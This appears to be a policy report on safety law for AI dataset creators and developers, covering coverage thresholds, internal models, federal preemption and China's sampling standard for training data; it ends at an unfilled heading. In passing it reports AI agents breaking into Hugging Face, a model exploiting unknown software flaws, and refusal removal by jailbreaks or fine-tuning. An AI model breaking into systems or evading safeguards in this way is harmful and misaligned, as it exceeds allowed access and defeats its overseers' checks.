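# Safety standards in law for dataset creators and language model developers, and the reports that could enforce them

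## How language models are built and what a safety law can reach

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. ChatGPT and Claude are products that run on such models. Safety laws for language models place duties on the people who make them, to prevent serious harms such as a model helping someone build a weapon, repeating private information, or escaping its operators' control. The two most important groups are dataset creators and developers. A dataset creator is anyone who collects, filters, labels, generates or sells data for training a model, whether or not they train one. A developer is an organisation that trains or substantially modifies a model. Many companies are both.

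A legal duty only works if it falls on someone who controls what it regulates at the time it applies. So it helps to know who does what at each stage of building a language model.

### From raw text to a released model

Developers get text by running crawlers (programs that visit web pages and copy them), downloading public collections, and buying or licensing private ones. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists the sources for its model Claude Opus 5. They include a public archive of web pages, datasets from the sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, licensed and other private collections, and pages that Anthropic's own crawler gathered between March 2024 and July 2026. The company also used conversations that users had agreed to share, synthetic data (material that other AI models generate), and physical texts it had acquired. The data totaled more than 10 trillion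 tokens (words or pieces of words) and over a billion images.

At 250 words a minute and three quarters of a word per token, one person would need about 250,000 working years to read 10 trillion tokens, so developers filter the text by machine. Simple rules remove duplicates and junk, and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) flag harmful material. These filters make mistakes, some of which affect particular groups. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the filters can discard legitimate text in dialects such as African American English.

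The developer then pre-trains the model by feeding it the filtered data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, has broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving towards a user.

Fine-tuning teaches the model how to behave, using much smaller datasets that people make with more care. Paid workers write good answers or pick the better of two, and the developer rewards the model for answers that people prefer or that a computer confirms are correct, such as solutions to maths problems. Synthetic data is replacing part of this work. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes how the data for this stage was filtered. Rules removed endless repetition,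 harmful content and personal information. Specialised models then removed samples that mixed languages unnaturally, and a further pass removed items that overlapped with the test questions. That left 871,000 samples, or 7.23 billion tokens. The same lone reader would need about 180 years to read them all, but a team could check a sizeable sample.

The last stages are evaluation, internal use and release. Anthropic's 2026 model report (or "system card") for Claude Mythos Preview describes them. Staff tested snapshots of the model from various points in training, including a version without safeguards. Outside groups, including government bodies, also ran tests. Early signs of unusual ability worried the company, so it held a 24-hour review before letting employees use the model widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model found and exploited flaws in major operating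 systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about. Anthropic then gave it only to a few partners, for defensive work.

That restricted release came in April, so for more than a month a company's own staff ran a model with these abilities while the public had no access to it. A law whose duties begin at public release would not cover any of this period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that this is also the period outsiders know least about.

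Developers release a model inside other software, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and they keep updating it after release. Later in 2026 Anthropic offered one set of weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 was available to everyone and had extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.1 was available to vetted users and had some of those safeguards relaxed. What a user could do with the model therefore depended on the surrounding software as well as on the training.

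### Who makes the datasets

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation and the best-known web archive, copies large parts of the public web and gives the copies away. Hugging Face mostly hosts other people's data, but it has also made open datasets of its own, such as FineWeb, which its staff filtered from Common Crawl's copies in 2024. Scale AI built its business on paying people to label examples by marking them up or rating them. Mercor recruits professionals to produce training data, which it sells to developers.

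The boundaries between these businesses are unclear. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) puts Scale AI and Mercor in a single category of data providers and annotators. Its map covers about 9,700 organisations and draws on more than 13,000 public documents. It is the most complete picture of the industry's links so far, but the paper acknowledges that public documents leave out private deals, and much of the trade in training data is private.

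A law also has to separate the people who assemble data from the people who wrote it. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes data creators, who produce the original material; hosts, who store it; aggregators, who define a collection without necessarily storing anything; and users, who train on it. Creators and hosts may not know that their material has ended up in a training set, so a safety duty on a blogger would achieve nothing. Aggregators choose what to include, and a law can regulate that choice.

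Responsibility for harmful training data is divided among the organisations that handle it. Suppose someone posts instructions for making a poison. An archive copies the page, a second organisation filters the archive but misses the page, a vendor mixes the filtered text with its own, and a developer buys the mixture. Each of these organisations can blame the others. Cen and colleagues describe this fragmented liability as a general feature of the industry, where many organisations jointly produce a system.

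Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly dealt with this by regulating the end of the chain. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) observes that existing rules focus on developers and providers of models, on the reasonable assumption that those who work with data producers know or control parts of the chain. That assumption probably holds for a labelling project that a developer commissions and supervises, but it is much weaker for a web archive that somebody else crawled years earlier.

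### Harms that enter through data, and harms that do not

Illegal material is the clearest case of a harm that enters through data. Copying or selling images of child sexual abuse is a crime even if no one trains a model on them. Crawled pages also contain personal information, and the scientific literature contains dangerous knowledge, such as detailed laboratory methods for growing a pathogen. Attackers can also plant poisoned data that gives a model a hidden or harmful behaviour.

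For some of these, cleaning the data works very well. A model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a particular person's social security number, or a specific abuse image, that wasn't in its training data, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues. Filtering also happens before the developer spends any money on training, and many of the relevant data laws already exist. But the paper goes too far when it concludes that AI governance could do without new regulatory frameworks.

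Filtering training data controls some model behaviours better than others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds signs that filtering can leave a model durably ignorant of complex subjects in science and engineering, but cannot rid it of simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Presumably a model can form an insult from ordinary words, but cannot so easily work out a branch of virology that was missing from its training data.

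Other failures have no counterpart in the data. The software's makers did not know about the flaws that Mythos Preview found, so no filter could have searched the training text for descriptions of them. A model rewarded during fine-tuning for pleasing people learns to flatter them. Users also find wordings that get round a model's refusals, and Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers. They also describe harm that builds up slowly, which even a line-by-line inspection of the training data would not have predicted. After a 16-year-old died by suicide in April 2025, his conversations with ChatGPT turned out to contain harmful advice and 1,275 mentions of suicide, spread over months and many separate chats.

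Regulating only the finished model would keep the number of regulated companies small and focus on the developer, who decides what to release, but it would leave some risks from data unaddressed. Developers cannot reliably remove a capability after training. Current "unlearning" methods suppress it in most situations, but a determined user can bring it back with clever prompts or a little further training. One dataset may also be used to train dozens of models, including some whose developers are too small for the model laws to cover. A developer that buys text cannot reconstruct where it came from unless the seller kept records.

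Regulating only the data also fails, because a dataset creator has no model to test and often cannot know what the buyer will do with the data. The same collection of virology papers might go into a medical search engine or a general chatbot with millions of users. So a safety law needs to place duties on dataset creators, for what they put into a collection and what they record about it, and on developers, for how the model behaves and who can use it.

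### Kinds of duty and kinds of law

Lawmakers can phrase a duty as a result to reach (a substantive standard), a step to take (a procedural safeguard), or information to hand over (a reporting duty). The examples below do not come from any particular statute.

| | Dataset creator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive standard | Keep harmful items below a fixed share of the dataset | Keep the model from giving usable help with a biological weapon |
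| Procedural safeguard | Scan every file against lists of known illegal images before sale | Test the model for dangerous abilities before staff use it |
| Reporting duty | Give buyers a record of where the data came from | Tell the authorities about a serious accident within a set time |

A substantive standard comes closest to what the public wants, but whoever writes it has to know where to set it. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) advised against precise requirements for training data for the time being. It argued that nobody yet understood the full range of risks in a dataset, so an overly specific rule might be useless or even harmful. It also argued that standards bodies might lack the expertise and access to find the problems themselves. China's standard-setters did the opposite and set a numerical limit.

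Procedural safeguards are easier to write and to check, but a company can follow every step and still release something dangerous. Reporting duties are the easiest to comply with, but on their own they make nothing safer. Ziosi and colleagues make this point about both documentation and incident reports, and add that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response. A report becomes useful when the law also sets a limit or prescribes a test, because a regulator can then check the reported result against it. If the law requires only the report, the regulator may have no power to act on what it learns.

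A statute can carry fines but is slow to change, so legislatures often let an agency fill in or update details through delegated rules. The EU AI Act, for instance, allows the European Commission to adjust the amount of computing that brings a model under the Act's strictest duties. Technical standards come from specialist bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and are not binding until a law or contract refers to them. Existing AI standards mostly address systems that do one narrow job.

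A code of practice falls between binding law and voluntary commitments. The EU's code for general-purpose models describes ways to comply with the AI Act. A developer may decline to sign it, but must then show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Voluntary commitments have no legal force. Leading AI companies made several at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and in June 2026 the US government set up a voluntary scheme under which companies can give it access to models before release. Such commitments can later become legal duties. California's statute requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework (a written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks) and makes them liable to fines if they break it.

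### From a research agenda to binding law

Much of this looked doubtful two years ago. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) set out a long research agenda, with a governance chapter that treated data and development separately. It described data as a promising "choke-point", because a law might prevent the misuse of some models by restricting the material needed to train them, such as biological data. It also discussed data trusts, organisations that would look after data on behalf of the people who made it, and named three technical obstacles to them: establishing where the data already on the internet came from, verifying that a developer trained a model on the dataset it claims to have used, and working out the relative value of each piece of data in a dataset.

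Anwar and colleagues were more pessimistic about rules for development. Companies held most of the knowledge of good practice, so regulators would depend on them to share it. Developers might move abroad, although the researchers thought this less of a worry for markets as large as the US or the EU. Developers might also hide what they were doing, and regulators had few tools to catch them. One way around the knowledge problem was to have companies propose their own standards, which would become binding once an outside party such as a regulator approved them. California later adopted much of this idea, but without the outside approval.

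Binding law has arrived quickly since then. China's interim measures on generative AI services had already been in force since August 2023. The EU enacted its AI Act in June 2024. Its duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an ambitious safety bill, in September 2024, but that month he signed AB 2013, on the disclosure of training data. SB 53, a lighter safety law, followed in September 2025, and both AB 2013 and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois duties on safety frameworks and outside audits begin a year later. The United States still has no federal statute of this kind.

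*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place obligations only on model developers. A firm that sells training data but doesn't train models has no duties under either state law. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered auditors and companies that rent out computing power.

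## Deciding which dataset creators and developers the law covers

A safety law misses dangerous models if its definitions are too narrow, and if they are too broad it subjects hobbyists and graduate students to rules meant for some of the largest companies in the world. Drafters have used six main tests, and most laws combine several of them: how much computing went into training a model, how much money its developer makes, what the model can do, whether the public can use it, how much someone has changed it, and whether a regulator has named it. Lawmakers designed these tests for models, so the tests need a lot of adapting to fit someone who only assembles data.

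### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts and so know in advance which duties will apply, whereas test scores are available only once there is a model to test.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 brought this measure into US policy. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, presumably because a small model that specialises in biology can still be dangerous. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but CSIS names it as the inspiration for the compute thresholds in later US bills. California, New York and Illinois all kept the 10^26 threshold but left out the biological one, so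 their laws don't cover a biology model trained on 10^24 operations.

The EU's main threshold is a tenth of the American one. Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the category with the strictest duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines says that a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers of models in this lower tier must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary, but don't have the extra safety duties.

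A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters (the model's weights) × training tokens. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The models below are hypothetical.

| Model | Training tokens | Training compute | EU line (10^25) | US state line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
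| 400 billion parameters | 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 400 billion parameters, 40 billion active per token | 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

The last row describes a common design in which each token passes through only part of the model, so the formula uses only the active parameters. As a result, two models of the same total size can fall on different sides of the EU threshold.

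The ordinary 400-billion-parameter model is only 4% short of the American threshold, so whether the law covers it may depend on which computation counts. SB 53 and a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), both add fine-tuning to the original training run. A little over 4 × 10^24 operations of fine-tuning would then bring the model under the law. Without such a rule, the developer could count only pre-training.

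### Revenue and spending

The US state laws impose more duties on covered developers with higher revenue. In California, every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report with each release and report critical safety incidents. Additional duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a large company cannot avoid these duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

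The figure was a political compromise. An earlier version of the bill set it at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Legislators raised it to answer opponents, and also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

A company's revenue is a reasonable guide to what it can afford, but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. If a laboratory raised $5 billion from investors and trained a frontier model before it had anything to sell, SB 53 would require the short report and the incident reports, but not a safety framework. The vetoed SB 1047 would instead have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis.

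The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act also counts spending. A "large" developer is one that both spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months and had revenue above $50 million. For a "very large" one, the figures are $10 billion and $5 billion. Because both conditions must be met, the laboratory with investors and no customers would still avoid the upper tiers. Deleting the revenue condition would solve this. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, adds a revenue test even for ordinary frontier developers, so the same laboratory might have no obligations under that draft.

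### Public availability and modification

California's AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data, applies to developers of any size. It covers generative AI that is, in the California Legislature's summary, "made publicly available to Californians", whether or not they pay. Anyone who substantially modifies a system counts as a developer, and fine-tuning can qualify if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. Two people who fine-tune a free model to answer legal questions and then put it online are covered. The law's narrow exemptions are for systems used solely for security and integrity or for operating aircraft, and for national security systems available only to federal bodies.

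It makes sense to apply a disclosure duty this widely when it is easy to meet, but not a duty to run months of biological-weapons tests. For duties like that, the EU sets a much higher threshold for making someone who modifies a model responsible for it. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes that a change does so if it used more than a third of the original training compute. In most cases, the modifier then only has to document its own changes and data. But the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* points out that if the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all of the safety duties.

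Hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model will reach that threshold. The StepFun fine-tuning dataset described earlier had 7.23 billion tokens. One pass over it with the ordinary 400-billion-parameter model would take about 1.7 × 10^22 operations. The threshold, a third of that model's training compute, is 3.2 × 10^25 operations, over 1,800 times as much. Someone could use fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals to help with weapons and stay far below the threshold.

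The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, handles this better. The Secretary of Commerce would set thresholds based on capability or other measures, and anyone whose modification pushed a model over one would become a covered developer, regardless of how much computing the modification used.

### Models used only inside a company

A law that covers only publicly available models leaves out those that only the company's own staff use, such as Mythos Preview in its first weeks. China's interim measures have this gap because they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public there.

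SB 53 covers internal models, at least in part. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, even if it never releases it. A large frontier developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. These summaries are confidential, although an earlier version of the bill would have made information about the assessments public. The public report is due only when the developer makes the model available to someone else.

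The EU AI Act's duties apply to models "placed on the market". The European Commission interprets this to include models used internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The Act is harder to apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

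The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed why it matters whether the law covers unreleased models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public during the incident, was also involved. The institute thinks Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the EU's reporting duty. If the internal model had been the only one involved, the duty might not have applied, though the break-in would have been just as serious. The institute would extend the duty to internal models with a foreseeable, substantial effect in the EU, but it isn't sure the Act's wording allows this.

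A draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, goes further. It would have government evaluators inside AI companies test models before the companies deploy them, even internally, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### When compute stops tracking capability

A fixed compute threshold covers a smaller share of dangerous models as training methods improve. The research group Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a little over two years, and a new model with that capability would then fall outside the US state laws.

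Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on text generated by a stronger one, can produce the same result much sooner. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned much smaller models on about 800,000 outputs from its R1 model, and they became far better at mathematics. Suppose the ordinary 400-billion-parameter model generates 2 trillion tokens and a 30-billion-parameter model trains on them. The training takes 3.6 × 10^23 operations. Generating the text takes another 1.6 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter per token. The total is about a fifth of the EU line. The small model won't match the large one at everything, but it may come close in the area that the text covers.

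Drafters can partly fix this through the counting rules. Technology's Legal Edge reports that under the EU guidelines, smaller variants made from a covered larger model stay covered. This rule works when a company distils its own model, but it is much harder to apply to a rival that collected the larger model's outputs through an ordinary customer account.

Lawmakers can also let a regulator adjust the threshold. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission this power and directs it to take better algorithms into account. California's legislators considered giving the Attorney General a similar power but took it out. Instead, from 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, which the Legislature may ignore. Under a 2025 US Senate bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric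 Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The July text of the FRONTIER Act directs the regulator to consider advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, but only gives it power to raise the threshold.

Letting a regulator designate individual models avoids the problem of a fixed line. The Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk category whatever its training compute. The European Commission's *Recital 111* lists what it should consider, including the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, and the tools a model can use. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will, but may present evidence that the model isn't among the most capable. The strict duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

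To designate a model, the regulator must first find out what it can do, and much of that information comes from the developer. A capability test has the same problem, and it also gives a company a reason not to examine its model closely. A compute threshold works better as the usual trigger, with designation for the models it misses.

The Institute for Law & AI has proposed another solution for SB 53's incident reports. The law currently requires reports only for incidents that involve a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it is not publicly known whether the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was that large. Under the institute's proposal, a frontier developer would have to report qualifying incidents involving any of its foundation models (broadly trained models that can do many kinds of task), whether released, internal or still in training.

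This would work well for the case that prompted it, because investigators would not need to determine how much compute an internal model had used before deciding whether the company should have reported it. It would also add little paperwork, since a small model that causes no incidents requires no reports. But companies that only distil other firms' models, and most fine-tuners, might never train anything above 10^26 operations, and then none of their models would be covered. The approach also suits incident reports better than testing, since a company shouldn't have to run weapons tests on every small translation model it builds. A state that adopted the proposal would still need designation to cover anyone who isn't already a frontier developer.

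### Covering dataset creators directly

These rules affect dataset creators only indirectly. California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act require developers to describe their data, and China's interim measures make the company providing the service responsible for using lawful sources. Dataset creators are affected mainly when a customer writes these requirements into a contract, and Common Crawl has no such contract with most of the developers who download its archive.

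A law could cover anyone who publishes or sells a dataset above a certain size, such as a trillion tokens. Size is easy to measure, and this rule would cover the big web collections that most language models depend on. But a few thousand laboratory protocols could do more harm than a trillion tokens of forum posts, and a seller could avoid the rule by dividing a large dataset into parts below the threshold.

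A test based on sensitive content would deal with the protocols. Biden's order is a partial precedent, since its lower threshold depended on the kind of data a model was trained on. A statute could list categories such as pathogen research, intimate images and medical records, but the wording would be difficult. A law covering any dataset that "contains" medical information would cover every large crawl of the web, while one covering only datasets "assembled to provide" such information would miss a creator who collected it through a careless crawl. A minimum number of sensitive records would be clearer, although creators would have to search their data to know whether they had reached it.

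Commercial supply is the easiest test to enforce. Firms such as Scale AI and Mercor have staff, customers and income, and can build the cost of checks into their prices. But the test would leave out Common Crawl and Hugging Face's FineWeb, which are free. A download count would cover them and measure influence more directly, though automated downloads inflate it, copies on other sites don't appear in it, and a private sale to the world's largest developer counts as one download.

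The case for exempting volunteers and researchers is strong. They can't pay to screen trillions of tokens, and many would stop publishing datasets if a mistake could bring a fine. Outsiders can inspect open datasets, so losing them would leave the public knowing less about training data, while private collections would be unaffected. But free datasets can also cause harm, and an exemption for all non-commercial datasets would have covered LAION-5B, a collection of billions of image links that a German non-profit had published for anyone to use. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found links to child abuse images in it, after developers had already used it to train image generators.

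The EU's rules for open-source models are a better example to follow. According to the European Commission, developers who release a model free of charge under a genuinely free licence do not have to write technical documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and the exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

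A similar rule for datasets could give creators of small free datasets very few duties beyond removing illegal material when someone reports it. It could require creators of large free datasets to keep basic records and compare images against lists of known illegal files, if the organisations holding those lists give them access. Commercial suppliers, and anyone who assembles material in the listed sensitive categories, would have the full set of duties. If a free dataset became very popular, its creator could move up a tier after several months' notice. Developers that profit from free data could pay for the remaining checks, since they have the money and choose what to train on.

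### Data and developers in other countries

A dataset creator may have no office or money in the country where developers use its data. A regulator in California would struggle to fine a volunteer group in Germany, but it can regulate the developer that brings the data into the state. A law could say that nobody may offer a covered model in the state unless its training data meets the state's standards, wherever it was assembled. Older collections without records would need a transition period, or a rule letting the developer run its own checks instead.

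The EU already regulates foreign developers in this way. A company outside the EU that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has the same duties as a European one and must normally appoint a representative in the EU. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that if another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the original developer remains responsible for the model unless it explicitly excluded that market. A dataset creator who publishes data worldwide has no equivalent duty or way to opt out.

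From January 2027, Illinois will require a large frontier developer to have a disclosure statement on file before it can operate a frontier model in the state. METR reports that operating without one can cost $1,000 a day. That is a very small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

### Federal override of state laws

Congress could also override the US state laws (preemption), but as of early December 2026 it has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

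The administration has also pressured individual states. Utah's HB 286 used the same 10^26 and $500 million tests as California. It passed a House committee without opposition, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, says that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its own AI law before any court ruled on the suits against it.

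Congress plainly has the power to override state AI laws, but support there for doing so has weakened. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, has since revised it to override only weaker state laws and may advance it without her Republican co-author. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three main federal bills now under consideration would override stronger state laws.

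Industry groups still want one national rulebook. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state laws with one would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a better argument from the group's president, Matt Schruers, that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, called three years "a lifetime in AI" in response to proposals to freeze state laws for that long.

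Schruers's point is a weak objection to the frontier laws, which reserve their heaviest duties for very large companies and use nearly the same definitions as one another. It would matter more if several states regulated dataset creators, who are smaller and more numerous, and each state chose its own tests. The July FRONTIER Act might not have prevented that, because it protected only "artificial intelligence developers". A company that sells training data but trains no models is probably not one, though a court could read the term more broadly. Under Trahan's revised version, someone would also have to decide whether a state law that covers more companies but requires less of each is stronger or weaker than the federal one.

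## Limiting harmful content in training data by sampling

After deciding whom a law covers, drafters have to decide what standards the data must meet. Nobody can read ten trillion tokens, so a numeric limit on harmful content has to rely on samples. China already has such a limit.

### The Chinese standard, step by step

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) is a Chinese national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) that took effect on 1 November 2025. Government institutes drafted it with universities and companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and DeepSeek. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard applies to "service providers", meaning anyone who offers AI-generated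 text, images, audio or video to the public.

Before collecting data, the provider must assess a random sample from each source it plans to use, such as a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. After collection, the provider samples each source again and may not train on any that is now above 5%. The second check is sensible because a crawler may collect material, such as old comment threads, that the first sample missed.

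Next, the provider must filter all of the data, using methods such as keyword lists, classifiers and human spot checks. The standard's guidance calls for at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. The keywords only have to cover political content and discrimination, so a list could meet the guidance with nothing on privacy or self-harm, but the classifiers have to cover every listed risk.

The provider then runs two tests, and the data must pass both. In the first, people check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. In the second, software checks at least 10% of each type, and at least 98% must pass. The standard also sets rules on provenance, suppliers and labelling staff, and requires a 90% pass rate for the finished model's output.

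A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), uses the same pass rates but samples from all the training data together, so a dataset can pass even if many of its images are harmful. If images make up a tenth of the items, a sample of 4,000 will contain about 400 images. Even if 30% of those images were harmful, the data would pass as long as no more than about 1% of the other items were harmful.

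The companion standard also has a much stricter check. An assessor draws at least 1,000 items from the filtered data, and the provider must have already logged any harmful ones and kept them out of training. If a dataset only just met the 96% limit, that sample would have about 40 harmful items. For a sample of 1,000 to have even a 50% chance of containing no harmful items, the harmful share would need to be below 0.07%. It is hard to see why the same document also allows a harmful share of 4%.

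### What counts as harmful

An appendix to GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
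| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy, damaging a reputation, endangering physical or mental health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance |

The source test uses the first four groups, which contain 29 risks.

Much of the first group is political censorship. An essay calling for an end to one-party rule could count against a dataset just as a terrorist recruitment video would. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, the rules are a way to make companies filter politically sensitive content out of training data, and chatbots must also pass an ideological test before release.

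The method would work just as well with a different list of harmful content. A democratic legislature could keep the source test, the filter and the samples, and replace the political entries with leaked medical records or incitement to violence. But it would have to set its own limits, since a 4% allowance might be acceptable for insults but not for images that are illegal to possess.

The list also has no entry for help with biological weapons or malicious software, although a catch-all for content that other laws prohibit may cover some of it. The standard's 2024 predecessor, translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), had a passage telling providers to watch for both, and for AI that could deceive people or copy itself. The 2025 standard omits this passage.

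### Legal status and enforcement

In Chinese standards, "GB" means mandatory and "GB/T" means recommended. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, a recommended standard becomes an obligation in practice when regulators rely on it, and services must meet these thresholds when they file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The standard's introduction says that it is partly meant to support filing and that it mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

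The 5% source limit and the duty to filter are in the main text of the standard. The 96% and 98% sampling tests were requirements in the 2024 document, but the standard puts them in an appendix labelled "for reference", so they are now formally less binding. The change may matter little in practice, because officials reviewing a filing need some test and these are ready to use.

Chinese authorities do check training data. The internet regulator began a campaign in April 2026 that covered the security of training datasets, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026) reported that authorities took down nine illegal open-source datasets in the first phase. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) adds that, according to the regulator,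 the companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training content by September.

Police inspections suggest that compliance is still poor. More than 60% of the companies inspected in 2026 had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used training data, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms inspected* (2026). The inspections covered models and services that companies had already filed or registered. IThome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) gives a fuller account of the police statement. The police described filing as an entry procedure, not proof of safety, and complained of data with no traceable source and written rules that companies had not put into practice.

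None of these reports gives a pass rate, so it is unclear how many companies failed the 5% or 96% tests. It is also unclear whether anyone outside the companies ran them. Police may also have picked firms they already suspected, in which case the 60% figure would overstate the problem across the industry. CSET is unsure whether China can enforce the stricter measures, because its AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) noted that some officials are also reluctant to regulate too much.

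### What a sample of 4,000 can show

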